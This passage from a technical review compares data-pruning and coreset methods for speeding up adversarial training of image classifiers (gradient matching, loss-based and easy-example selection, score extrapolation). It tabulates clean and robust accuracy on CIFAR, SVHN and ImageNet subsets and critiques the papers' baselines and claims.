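| WideResNet, PGD | CIFAR-10, 50% | 86.3 → 83.5 | 45.5 → 42.2 | 2,713 → 1,364 |
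| ResNet-18, PGD | SVHN, 30% | 95.3 → 95.6 | 53.0 → 50.4 | 389 → 126 |
| WideResNet, PGD | SVHN, 30% | 95.8 → 96.1 | 45.3 → 45.5 | 2,714 → 874 |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | ImageNet-100, 50% | 59.9 → 56.5 | 23.7 → 21.9 | 2,366 → 1,360 |
| ResNet-34, PGD | ImageNet-100, 50% | 67.1 → 65.2 | 40.5 → 40.7 | 855 → 404 |

The time savings were close to those expected from the subset fraction. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, and rose slightly on SVHN. Robust accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points in four settings, barely changed in two and rose in two, with no similar pattern across datasets.

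CRAIG usually came within one percentage point of GRAD-MATCH. The main exception was TRADES on WideResNet, where CRAIG reached 43.8%, below the full-data result, and GRAD-MATCH reached 47.8%, above it. Both algorithms are designed to approximate the same gradient, so the four-point gap suggests that individual results on the larger network could be off by several points.

In a variant of the PGD experiment on ResNet-18, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained on adversarial versions of the selected images and clean versions of the other half. With CRAIG, this raised clean accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.1% to 39.8%, and it took only four minutes longer.

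### Perceptual attacks and single-step training

To check that gradient matching also works with unusual attacks, Dolatabadi and colleagues tried it with perceptual adversarial training. This method limits how different the attacked image looks, as measured by a neural network's internal features, rather than how much each pixel changes. They then tested the trained networks on several attacks not used in training.

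On CIFAR-10, using a 40% subset chosen with CRAIG cut training time from 1,683 to 767 minutes. Average accuracy under the four unseen attacks fell from 48.0% to 46.6%. Accuracy under one of them, AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, fell more, from 38.0% to 33.9%.

The average is more misleading on ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet. With half the data, the average only went from 53.2% to 53.1%, because a large gain against one attack offset losses against the other four. Accuracy under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly, rose from 19.3% to 37.5%, while accuracy under each of the others fell, by about five points on average. Clean accuracy also fell, from 91.2% to 87.0%. It isn't clear why pruning helped so much against StAdv.

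The results were clearer with single-step training, where halving the data barely changed robust accuracy. On all of CIFAR-10, 60 epochs of FGSM training with a random start took 31.1 minutes and reached 47.5% robust accuracy. On half the data, chosen by GRAD-MATCH, it took 16.4 minutes and reached 47.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 82.5%. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023), which proposes a rival selection method, repeated the experiment and added AutoAttack, a stronger test. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.0% with all the data and 40.9% with half, and clean accuracy again fell, by 3.5 points.

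### Why did pruning seem to help PGD training?

Discarding half the data for much of PGD training on ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 41.4% to 45.2%, the oddest result in the first table. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because both figures are averages over five runs and CRAIG gave nearly the same gain.

Robust overfitting could explain why the network trained on half the data finished with higher robust accuracy than the one trained on all of it. Training on half the data involves about half as many weight updates, so the network has less opportunity to overfit before training ends. If the full-data network's robust accuracy peaked and then declined, the other network could finish ahead even if its own peak was no higher.

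To test whether halving the number of epochs would work as well as halving the data, Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated PGD training on WideResNet with half as many epochs, making the learning-rate cuts earlier to match. They did not run a direct test on ResNet-18. The table below compares the shortened WideResNet runs with the full-length ones, using the GRAD-MATCH results. The third column converts each run to the equivalent number of epochs on the full data, ignoring the small overhead of selection.

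| Training data | Epochs | Equivalent full-data epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 120 | 86.3 | 45.5 | 2,713 |
| 50% subset | 120 | about 60 | 83.5 | 42.2 | 1,364 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 86.8 | 48.9 | 1,024 |
| 50% subset | 60 | about 30 | 84.3 | 49.0 | 523 |

Training times can be compared only between runs of the same length. The full-data run took 22.6 minutes per epoch in the long experiment but 17.1 in the short one, so something other than the training method must have changed, perhaps the hardware or software.

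Halving the length of training on all the data raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points and clean accuracy by half a point. Robust overfitting would produce this result, and it means the 45.5% from the long run was a poor baseline. The same happened on SVHN, where the shorter full-data run reached 47.7%, compared with 45.3% for the longer one.

The two middle rows compare pruning with early stopping at about the same amount of computation. Sixty epochs on all the data gave 48.9%, and 120 epochs with the subset gave 42.2%. Shortening the original 120-epoch run was therefore a much better way to halve its computation than pruning the data.

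The last two rows are the strongest evidence for gradient matching. The subset matched the robust accuracy of a full-data run that had not overfitted as badly, using half the computation, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On SVHN, the short run with a 30% subset was slightly more robust than the short run on all the data, at 47.9%, and took 394 minutes instead of 1,431.

But the right control for a 60-epoch run on half the data is about 30 epochs on all the data, which uses the same amount of computation and is a quarter of the original length. Dolatabadi and colleagues report no such run. Halving the training from 120 epochs to 60 improved robustness, so halving it again might reduce robustness very little. If 30 full-data epochs also reached 49%, the subset would have saved no computation, but if they reached only 45%, pruning would have a real advantage.

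These runs make robust overfitting a plausible cause of the gain on ResNet-18, but they don't prove it. On WideResNet, the long subset run did worse than the long full-data run. It also lost more relative to its short version, 6.8 points compared with 3.4 for the full-data run. So pruning did not protect that network from overfitting, and may have made it worse because the network trained on the same images repeatedly.

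There is other evidence that the ResNet-18 baseline was weak. When *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* repeated PGD training on the same network and dataset, the full data gave 52.1% robust accuracy, more than ten points above the original result. The re-run used a weaker test attack, PGD-20, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Its learning rate also started at 0.1, ten times the original rate, and fell much earlier. With this schedule, training on gradient-matched subsets of 5% to 20% gave robust accuracy 1.3 to 2.8 points lower than training on the full data. The gain from pruning had disappeared at these sizes, though the re-run did not include a 50% subset.

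### Smaller subsets and AutoAttack

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on 30% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100. They selected the subsets with Adv-GRAD-MATCH or with Adv-GLISTER, which uses validation loss instead of gradient matching. The training objective was either TRADES or MART, which is similar but puts more weight on examples the network misclassifies. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the speed-up in brackets. It includes Bullet-Train, an existing method that saves time by using less computation to attack some examples.

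| Data, objective and subset fraction | Full data | Adv-GLISTER | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | Bullet-Train alone | Bullet-Train with Adv-GRAD-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 30% | 49.1% | 41.6% (3.45×) | 42.2% (3.01×) | 47.9% (2.16×) | 41.9% (4.76×) |
| CIFAR-10, MART, 30% | 46.9% | 39.9% (3.44×) | 41.0% (3.09×) | 43.8% (1.65×) | 39.5% (4.27×) |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, 50% | 23.4% | 20.6% (1.91×) | 20.4% (1.88×) | 23.9% (2.23×) | 20.2% (3.67×) |
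| CIFAR-100, MART, 50% | 22.7% | 19.8% (2.02×) | 21.2% (2.00×) | 21.6% (1.64×) | 18.7% (2.72×) |

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, tripling the training speed lowered robust accuracy by about seven percentage points. Clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 77.6% with Adv-GLISTER and to 75.7% with Adv-GRAD-MATCH.

These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that pruned training achieves "similar or superior robust (and clean) accuracy" to training on all the data. No pruned run matched the corresponding full-data run in clean accuracy or under AutoAttack, though a few did better under PGD, a weaker attack. For example, Adv-GRAD-MATCH with MART on CIFAR-100 reached 26.1% under PGD-50, compared with 25.1% for the full data, but only 21.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 22.7%.

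On CIFAR-100 with TRADES, Bullet-Train alone beat both pruning methods on speed and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it kept far more robustness than pruning but was slower. Combining Bullet-Train with pruning gave the largest speedups, up to 5.66 times with Adv-GLISTER, whose robust accuracy was 40.8%. Someone who already accepts the accuracy loss from pruning can add Bullet-Train with little further loss. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it cut Adv-GRAD-MATCH's time per epoch from 138 to 87 seconds and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Adding pruning to Bullet-Train lowered accuracy by about six points in the same experiment.

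**Subset size.** With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Adv-GRAD-MATCH reached 35.9% robust accuracy under PGD-50 with a 10% subset, 45.8% with 30%, 47.9% with 50% and 49.2% with 70%. Training on the full data gave 51.8%. Li and colleagues recommend a 30% subset because most of the improvement came between 10% and 30%. Adv-GRAD-MATCH came closer to full-data accuracy with MART, where a 70% subset reached 52.0% and the full data 52.6%.

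At the same 50% fraction with TRADES, Li and colleagues lost four points of robust accuracy and Dolatabadi and colleagues lost 2.7. Their full-data baselines differ more than these losses do. Both groups trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and tested it with PGD-50 and ten restarts, but Li and colleagues got 51.8% and Dolatabadi and colleagues got 44.2%. The less robust network had higher clean accuracy (85.4% compared with 82.7%), which is what a smaller TRADES penalty would produce. Even with a 30% subset, Li and colleagues trained a more robust network than Dolatabadi and colleagues did with the full data, so the difference in losses is weak evidence about which selection method is better.

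Doubling the training to 200 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy with the 30% Adv-GRAD-MATCH subset from 42.2% to 43.6%. Full-data accuracy fell from 49.1% to 47.5%, which again looks like robust overfitting. The gap narrowed from 6.9 points to 3.9, and about half of that change came from the drop in full-data accuracy. At the reported speed-up of 2.75 times, 200 epochs on the subset take as long as about 73 epochs on the full data. Training on the full data for 100 epochs takes 1.4 times as long and gives 5.4 points more accuracy.

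### Gradient-matched subsets against random ones

A selection method is useful only if it beats a random subset of the same size. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with random subsets, although they criticise an earlier pruning method for losing to random selection. Dolatabadi and colleagues made this comparison for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and found that GRAD-MATCH gave a lower robust error than random subsets at every size they tried. A longer warm start generally helped slightly.

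Two later papers repeated the comparison while testing their own selection methods. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* kept a 30-epoch warm start on all the data. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a new network on the subsets without a warm start, using CRAIG to select a new matched subset every 20 epochs. Their results for random subsets come from a separate experiment with the same network and PGD-20 test. The table gives robust accuracy with TRADES.

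| Data | Warm start | Subset fraction | Random subset (%) | Gradient-matched subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 epochs | 5% | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 epochs | 20% | 44.1 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 5% | 23.8 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 20% | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 40% | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 60% | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 5% | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 20% | 14.1 | 12.7 |
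| CIFAR-100 | None | 40% | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60% | 22.4 | 17.5 |

With a warm start, gradient-matched subsets beat random ones by seven to ten points, and by about 15 with PGD training instead of TRADES. They also took longer to train on, with the 5% matched subset taking 152 minutes and the random one 111. Using that extra time to train on more random data would not have closed the gap, because the 20% random subset took 146 minutes and reached only 44.1%. However, the warm start alone must have taken about 100 minutes, given that the full 100 epochs took 332. These runs mainly test whether a small subset can preserve and refine the robustness that a network has already learned from all the data, and gradient-matched subsets were clearly better at that than random ones.

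Gradient-matched subsets had a smaller advantage over random ones when the network was trained on the subset from the beginning. On CIFAR-10 the advantage shrank as the subset grew, and it was gone at 60%. On CIFAR-100, random subsets were better from 20% upwards, by almost five points at 60%. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their method with a warm start, so these results do not test the full method, but they do suggest that matching the gradient is not enough to make a good training set on a harder dataset. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) tested a related method that attacks only a quarter of each batch. It also gained little from gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 32.2% robust accuracy compared with 30.2% for random choice.

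Much of the remaining benefit seems to come from reselecting the subset during training. Ramesh and colleagues also tested a version that chose the subset once and kept it. On CIFAR-10 this beat random selection only at 5%, and at 20% it reached 36.1%, compared with 40.3% with regular reselection. In the short WideResNet runs of Dolatabadi and colleagues, more frequent reselection also helped a little. CRAIG reached 48.9% when it reselected every ten epochs, 50.3% every five and 50.1% every epoch. Going from every ten epochs to every five added only six minutes to a 517-minute run.

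## Is it better to remove easy examples or hard ones?

Gradient matching chooses examples as a group, but simpler methods score each example separately, usually by how hard it is for the network to learn, and remove those with the highest or lowest scores. In adversarial training, removing easy examples has usually harmed robust accuracy more than removing hard ones, and removing a small share of the hardest can raise it. However, clean accuracy tends to fall, and computing the scores can take more time than training on fewer examples saves.

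### How to score an example

Let *p<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives image *x* after epoch *t*, and let *y* be the correct class. The simplest score is the loss at one epoch:

$$\ell_t(x)=-\log p_t(y\mid x)$$

One epoch can mislead, because a network may get an image right in one epoch and wrong in the next. The accumulated 0-1 loss counts how many of the first T epochs ended with the network misclassifying the image:

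$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c\, p_t(c\mid x)\neq y\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. An image that the network gets wrong in the first four epochs and right in every later one scores 4.

EL2N, short for error L2-norm, also depends on how wrong the network was. It is the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer **y**, written as a one for the right class and zeros for the others:

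$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|p_t(x)-\mathbf{y}\big\|_2$$

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and one wrong class 0.6. The loss is then 0.92, the 0-1 loss for that epoch is 1, and the distance is 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the three values are 0.36, 0 and 0.42.

The average input gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to the pixels:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell_t(x)\big\|_2$$

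Moving an image a short distance *r* in the direction of this gradient raises the loss by about *r* times the gradient's length, so an image with a low score probably needs a larger change before the network misclassifies it.

### Pruning by loss at the third epoch

Kaufmann and colleagues pruned the data once, at the third epoch, using each image's loss at that point. They tried removing the images with the lowest loss, those with the highest, equal numbers from both ends, or a random selection. They then continued training all the networks using FGSM with a random start and tested them with AutoAttack. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits.

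On CIFAR-10, removing low-loss images did by far the most damage to both clean and robust accuracy, even though the network already classifies these images confidently and many are probably redundant. Removing high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was only slightly lower than with random removal.

The table compares random removal with the combined rule, which removes equal numbers of the easiest and hardest examples. The paper uses *p* in some places for the share of images removed and in others for the share kept. Here it must mean the share removed, so runs with *p* = 0.6 kept 40% of the images, because they took about 16 minutes, compared with 18 for half the data and 30 for all of it.

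| Data | Subset fraction | Combined rule: clean (%) | Combined rule: robust (%) | Random: clean (%) | Random: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 79.7 | 44.6 | 79.7 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70.7 | 37.8 | 73.3 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 50.6 | 25.3 | 64.0 | 33.5 |
| MNIST | 100% | 97.7 | 70.1 | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| MNIST | 80% | 94.1 | 67.4 | 97.8 | 60.8 |
| MNIST | 40% | 94.6 | 70.1 | 98.0 | 65.5 |

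On CIFAR-10, the combined rule was worse than random removal, by eight points of robust accuracy when only 40% of the images remained. On MNIST, it was five to seven points better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 40% subset of MNIST was slightly more robust than the full data, but the difference was 0.06 points and the standard deviation across single runs was more than seven points. The results for random subsets were also noisy, with 80% of the images giving lower robust accuracy than 40%.

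They attribute the difference between the datasets to how well separated the classes are. MNIST digits form dense clusters that lie far apart, so a few examples are enough to mark out each class. In CIFAR-10 the classes overlap more, and the network needs more examples to tell them apart.

The early cut may matter too, because after three epochs on CIFAR-10, a high loss may only mean that the network has not yet learned an image. Kaufmann and colleagues tested later cuts only with random removal, which doesn't depend on the quality of any score.

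### A model of robust and fragile features

Kaufmann and colleagues use a simple model to explain why high-loss images matter more for clean accuracy than for robustness. The model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has one robust feature, which equals either the label or its opposite, and *d* fragile features, each of which is random noise plus the label times a small number η. With η = 3/√*d*, the average of the fragile features has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

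For example, if *d* is 10,000, then η is 0.03. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses the average of the fragile features, and a classifier that relies on them drops to about 0.1% accuracy. The same shift cannot change the sign of the robust feature. A classifier that uses only the robust feature therefore keeps its accuracy under attack, although it is less accurate on clean data. Adversarial training should produce a similar classifier.

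The model also has two kinds of example, which differ in how often the robust feature matches the label. Suppose it matches for 95% of "robust" examples and 70% of "fragile" ones, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A classifier that uses only this feature has a high loss on the examples where the feature is wrong, which are 5% of the robust examples and 30% of the fragile ones. Removing all of these high-loss examples raises the share of robust examples from 50% to 58%, while removing low-loss examples lowers it.

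This fits the CIFAR-10 result that low-loss images matter most for robustness. It also explains the loss of clean accuracy, because the discarded examples would have taught the network fragile features that help on clean images. But the model leaves out the value of more data. If purer data were all that mattered, removing high-loss images from CIFAR-10 should have beaten random removal under attack, and it did not.

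### Removing the hardest images late in training

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured each image's difficulty over a much longer period of training. They trained WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-10 on all of CIFAR-10, summed each image's 0-1 loss until epoch 90, then removed either the hardest or the easiest images and continued to epoch 110. They tested robustness with adaptive AutoAttack, a more efficient attack related to AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255.

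| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points and left clean accuracy unchanged.

Smaller cuts had smaller effects. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points for PGD training and 0.6 for TRADES. Robust accuracy also rose on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, another set of labelled photographs. Most of these gains were below two points, and one was only 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the gains appeared only under the stronger test. Under an ordinary PGD attack, the pruned networks did slightly worse than those trained on the full data. The choice of score mattered little. In TRADES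 training, pruning by EL2N or by the ordinary loss also raised robust accuracy, by 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively.

Whether removing hard examples helps depends on the size of the attack. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested at ε = 4/255, removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points with PGD training and lowered it by 0.2 with TRADES. At 2/255, it lowered robust accuracy with both objectives. A smaller attack leaves more images learnable, so fewer are worth removing.

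At ε = 8/255, removing images improved robust accuracy until about 20% were gone, after which accuracy began to decline. The turning point varies with attack size and probably with dataset, and Lee and colleagues found no practical way to predict it.

This schedule saves very little time. Leaving out 20% of the images for the last 20 of 110 epochs saves the equivalent of four full epochs, or 3.6% of the total. Removing them from the start would save 20%, but obtaining the scores would first require training a network for 90 epochs. This only makes sense if several later runs can share the scores.

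In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest images from the start. Robust accuracy at the end of PGD training was 48.8%, compared with 46.1% for the full data. Both figures are below the 51.8% in the table above. The full-data baseline had probably lost several points to robust overfitting, so this experiment mainly suggests that hard images contribute to that loss.

### Do networks only memorise hard images?

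Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising their labels, which does not help the network resist attacks on new images. They tested this in three ways.

One experiment compared a network trained with the 5,000 hardest images to one trained without them. The network trained with them reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, while the other got 0%. When the experiment was repeated with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many of them correctly under attack.

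This result follows partly from how the images were selected. The hardest images are those that one network kept getting wrong, so a similar network that never trains on them will probably get them wrong too. The more informative finding is that training on the rest of CIFAR-10, 45,000 images, did not help the network classify them.

The second test used only 10,000 images for training. In ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 were nearly as useful as the easiest, giving 77.6% clean accuracy rather than 78.5%. In adversarial training at ε = 8/255, the easiest gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, while the hardest gave 19.9% and 8.7%. Random guessing would give 10%. The hard images do contain useful information about their classes, but the gap widened steadily with the size of the attack, so attacks apparently destroy that information easily.

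An earlier experiment in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) supports this. PGD training on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images also failed, with severe robust overfitting. Training on 10,000 random images led to overfitting too, but training on the easiest 10,000 did not. According to Lee and colleagues, those subsets contained equal numbers of images from each class, so the failure was not simply due to some classes being overrepresented.

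Lee and colleagues also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Final robust accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%. Giving the 5,000 easiest images random labels instead made robust accuracy decline throughout training. The correct labels of the hardest images thus seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness, although they improve clean accuracy.

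### What the theorems prove

The first of two simple models that accompany these experiments is a linear classifier with two classes. An image lies at distance *d* on the correct side of the decision boundary. If all image vectors have about the same length, the length of the loss gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>*d*</sup>). An attack moves the image ε closer to the boundary.

If a hard image is at distance 1 and an easy one is at distance 4, their values without an attack are 0.27 and 0.02. An attack with ε = 1 raises them to 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that an attack always widens this gap if ε is less than the average of the two distances. They also observed this effect on CIFAR-10, where a larger ε raised the EL2N scores of hard images considerably and those of easy images very little.

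The second model deals with memorisation. Normal examples have a robust feature and many fragile ones. Hard examples have the fragile features but no robust feature. They also have a "memorisation feature", which is as reliable as a robust feature during training but only as weak as a fragile one on new data. Given *m* normal and *n* hard examples, adversarial training ignores the fragile features and divides its weight between the other two:

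$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{memorised}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. Adding more hard examples shifts weight towards the memorised feature. Lee and colleagues prove that this shift lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples. On hard test examples, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. If hard examples are a small enough minority, overall clean accuracy rises, which matches the trade-off in their pruning experiment.

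These theorems show that the explanation is consistent, but most of the result comes from the assumptions. One assumption is that hard examples contain nothing robust. The effect on normal examples also depends on a constant bias *b* in the classifier. Normal examples have no memorisation feature, so the classifier's output for them is *w*<sub>robust</sub> times the robust feature, plus *b*. If *b* were zero, reducing *w*<sub>robust</sub> would never change the sign of the output, and hard examples would not harm normal ones.

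Difficulty varies gradually across real images, but the model also divides examples sharply into normal and hard, so it implies that removing more hard examples always helps robustness. On CIFAR-10, pruning beyond about the hardest 20% seems to remove images that still contain robust features.

### Softening the labels of hard images

Because the right cut-off is so difficult to find, Lee and colleagues recommend keeping every image and making the labels of hard ones less certain. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with something lower and spreads the remainder over the other classes. In their version, an image with difficulty *s*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has a target probability for its correct class of

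$$1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

With λ = 0.5, the easiest CIFAR-10 image keeps a target of 1 for its correct class. An image with *s* = 0.4 gets 0.8, and the hardest gets 0.5, with the other half shared equally among the nine wrong classes. The lower targets put less pressure on the network to memorise the one-hot label.

Smoothing the hard images more heavily worked better than pruning. Robust accuracy with PGD training on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.8% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 87.1%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave only 52.0% robust accuracy, so the benefit came from concentrating it on the hard ones.

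Smoothing saves no computation, because every image stays in training and still has to be attacked, but the results may help with pruning. Difficulty scores from the first 50 epochs worked as well as scores from 90, and even scores from the first ten raised robust accuracy to 53.3%, although clean accuracy fell to 84.1%. Lee and colleagues did not test whether such early scores are also good enough for choosing images to remove. If they are, pruning could begin much sooner and save more time.

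### EasyCore: keeping only the easiest images

Ramesh and colleagues kept much less of the data, as little as 5%. Their method, EasyCore, trains one network and saves a copy after each epoch. It then calculates each image's average input gradient norm across these copies and keeps the images with the lowest averages. It selects them once, before adversarial training begins.

They argue that images with low scores are typical of their class and lie far from the decision boundary. In a map of the network's internal features, the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images formed a compact cluster for each class, while the 10,000 hardest lay at the edges and mixed with other classes. On a small artificial two-class dataset, training on the easiest 720 of 1,200 points produced a simpler boundary than training on all of them. A simpler boundary leaves more room around typical examples, so an attack has to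 change them more to succeed.

The first experiments used ordinary training without any attacks. With 60% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore reached 56.1% robust accuracy and a random subset reached 49.5%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 31.9% and 24.5%. But with 20% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore was almost three points worse than random. It also lowered clean accuracy in every CIFAR test, by as much as seven points.

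These robust accuracies are not comparable with others for the same datasets, because the attack limit was ε = 8/2550, a tenth of the usual 8/255 and less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The small value appears to be intentional, since the paper gives it repeatedly and calls the attack weak. The ordinary-training results therefore show that easy subsets make a network slightly less fragile, but they don't show that these subsets can replace adversarial training.

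The TRADES experiments limited perturbations to the usual 8/255 on CIFAR and to 4/255 on ImageNet-100, and tested robustness with PGD-20. On ImageNet-100, Ramesh and colleagues chose the same number of examples from each class.

| Data | Subset fraction | EasyCore: clean (%) | EasyCore: robust (%) | Random: clean (%) | Random: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 48.8 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 23.8 |
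| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 68.1 | 38.7 | 66.9 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 75.7 | 44.5 | 74.8 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79.5 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 22.2 | 11.9 | 19.8 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 39.1 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 46.3 | 23.5 | 43.0 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 50.3 | 25.5 | 47.5 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5% | 27.4 | 22.4 | 25.3 | 19.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 20% | 53.9 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 41.8 |
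| ImageNet-100 | 40% | 64.1 | 51.7 | 63.1 | 52.8 |

EasyCore beat random selection under attack in all but one of these comparisons, and it usually improved clean accuracy too. Easy images did better here than the loss-based cuts of Kaufmann and colleagues would suggest. This may be because EasyCore's score came from a whole training run instead of one early epoch, but the studies also used different training attacks and different tests.

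EasyCore also compares well with gradient matching when neither method has a warm start. With 60% of CIFAR-10, training on EasyCore's subset gave robust accuracy two points higher than training on subsets that CRAIG reselected every 20 epochs. The two were about equal at 40%, and CRAIG was ahead at 5% and 20%. On CIFAR-100, EasyCore led by four to eight points at every size. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that reselection harms robustness on harder datasets by letting difficult images back into training.

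They report no full-data result in the same setting, so the table compares ways to choose a subset but doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training on one. They also did not use AutoAttack. The ImageNet-100 figures look particularly high. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 41.8% robust accuracy here, while Dolatabadi and colleagues reached only 23.7% by training on all of it with the same type of network, objective and ε. The training settings or the strength of the test must have differed a great deal, so only the comparisons within each paper are useful.

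The reported times leave out the run that produces the scores. Suppose that run takes 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, or 5 million passes, and calculating the gradients for every saved copy of the network takes another 5 million. TRADES training on a 20% subset for 100 epochs with a ten-step attack takes about 11 million passes. The total is 21 million, compared with 55 million for the full data, so training is 2.6 times faster instead of five times. The extra computation matters less if the scores can be reused, and Ramesh and colleagues argue that they can, because different networks tend to rank images similarly.

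### Estimating scores from a sample

If scoring the examples requires adversarial training on the full dataset, pruning saves no computation, at least for a single run. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl et al., 2024) therefore scores only a sample of images and estimates the scores of the rest.

Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates during training. It is the standard deviation of that probability over ten consecutive epochs, averaged over the whole run. An image scores zero if its probability stays at 0.95 or stays at 0.05, so pruning the lowest-scoring images removes both the easiest ones and those the model never learns.

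Nieth and colleagues first tested the score itself, without any estimation. They trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and calculated dynamic uncertainty from either the attacked images in adversarial training or clean images in ordinary training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a limit on either the change to each pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

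| Attack limit | Subset fraction | Scores from attacked images (%) | Scores from ordinary training (%) | Random (%) | Full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | 75% | 52.6 | 50.2 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| 8/255 per pixel value | 50% | 41.0 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 54.2 |
| 128/255 Euclidean | 75% | 72.8 | 71.5 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| 128/255 Euclidean | 50% | 66.9 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 73.0 |

Scores from attacked images gave better results than scores from clean images in every row of the table. When half the data was removed, the two versions of the score overlapped by only 37% in the images they removed, so the images that matter in adversarial training evidently differ from those that matter in ordinary training. Removing a quarter of the data reduced performance only slightly. With half removed, random selection did almost four points better than selection by score against the usual per-pixel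 attack.

Nieth and colleagues report that removing a quarter of the images made training 1.55 times faster in the first row of the table. Using fewer images can explain a speedup of at most 1.33 times, so something else must have contributed, such as an earlier best epoch. The reported speedup also excludes the time spent on the full adversarial training run that produced the scores.

Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, turned the estimation step into a general method. It trains a network on a random sample and records the scores of those images. The network then converts every image in the dataset into a list of features. For each unscored image, the method finds the *k* scored images with the most similar features and averages their scores, giving closer ones more weight:

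$$\hat{s}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-D_i}\, s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-D_i}}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of the *i*-th neighbour and *D<sub>i</sub>* its distance from *x*. A second version trains a small neural network on a graph of neighbouring images to predict the scores, but the adversarial experiments used only the averaging method.

In ordinary training, scoring a 20% sample of the images and estimating the remaining scores roughly halved the total time. Removing half of ImageNet this way took 687 minutes, including the final training, compared with 1,367 when every image was scored. But accuracy was 58.7%, barely above the 58.6% from random removal, while scoring every image gave 59.1%.

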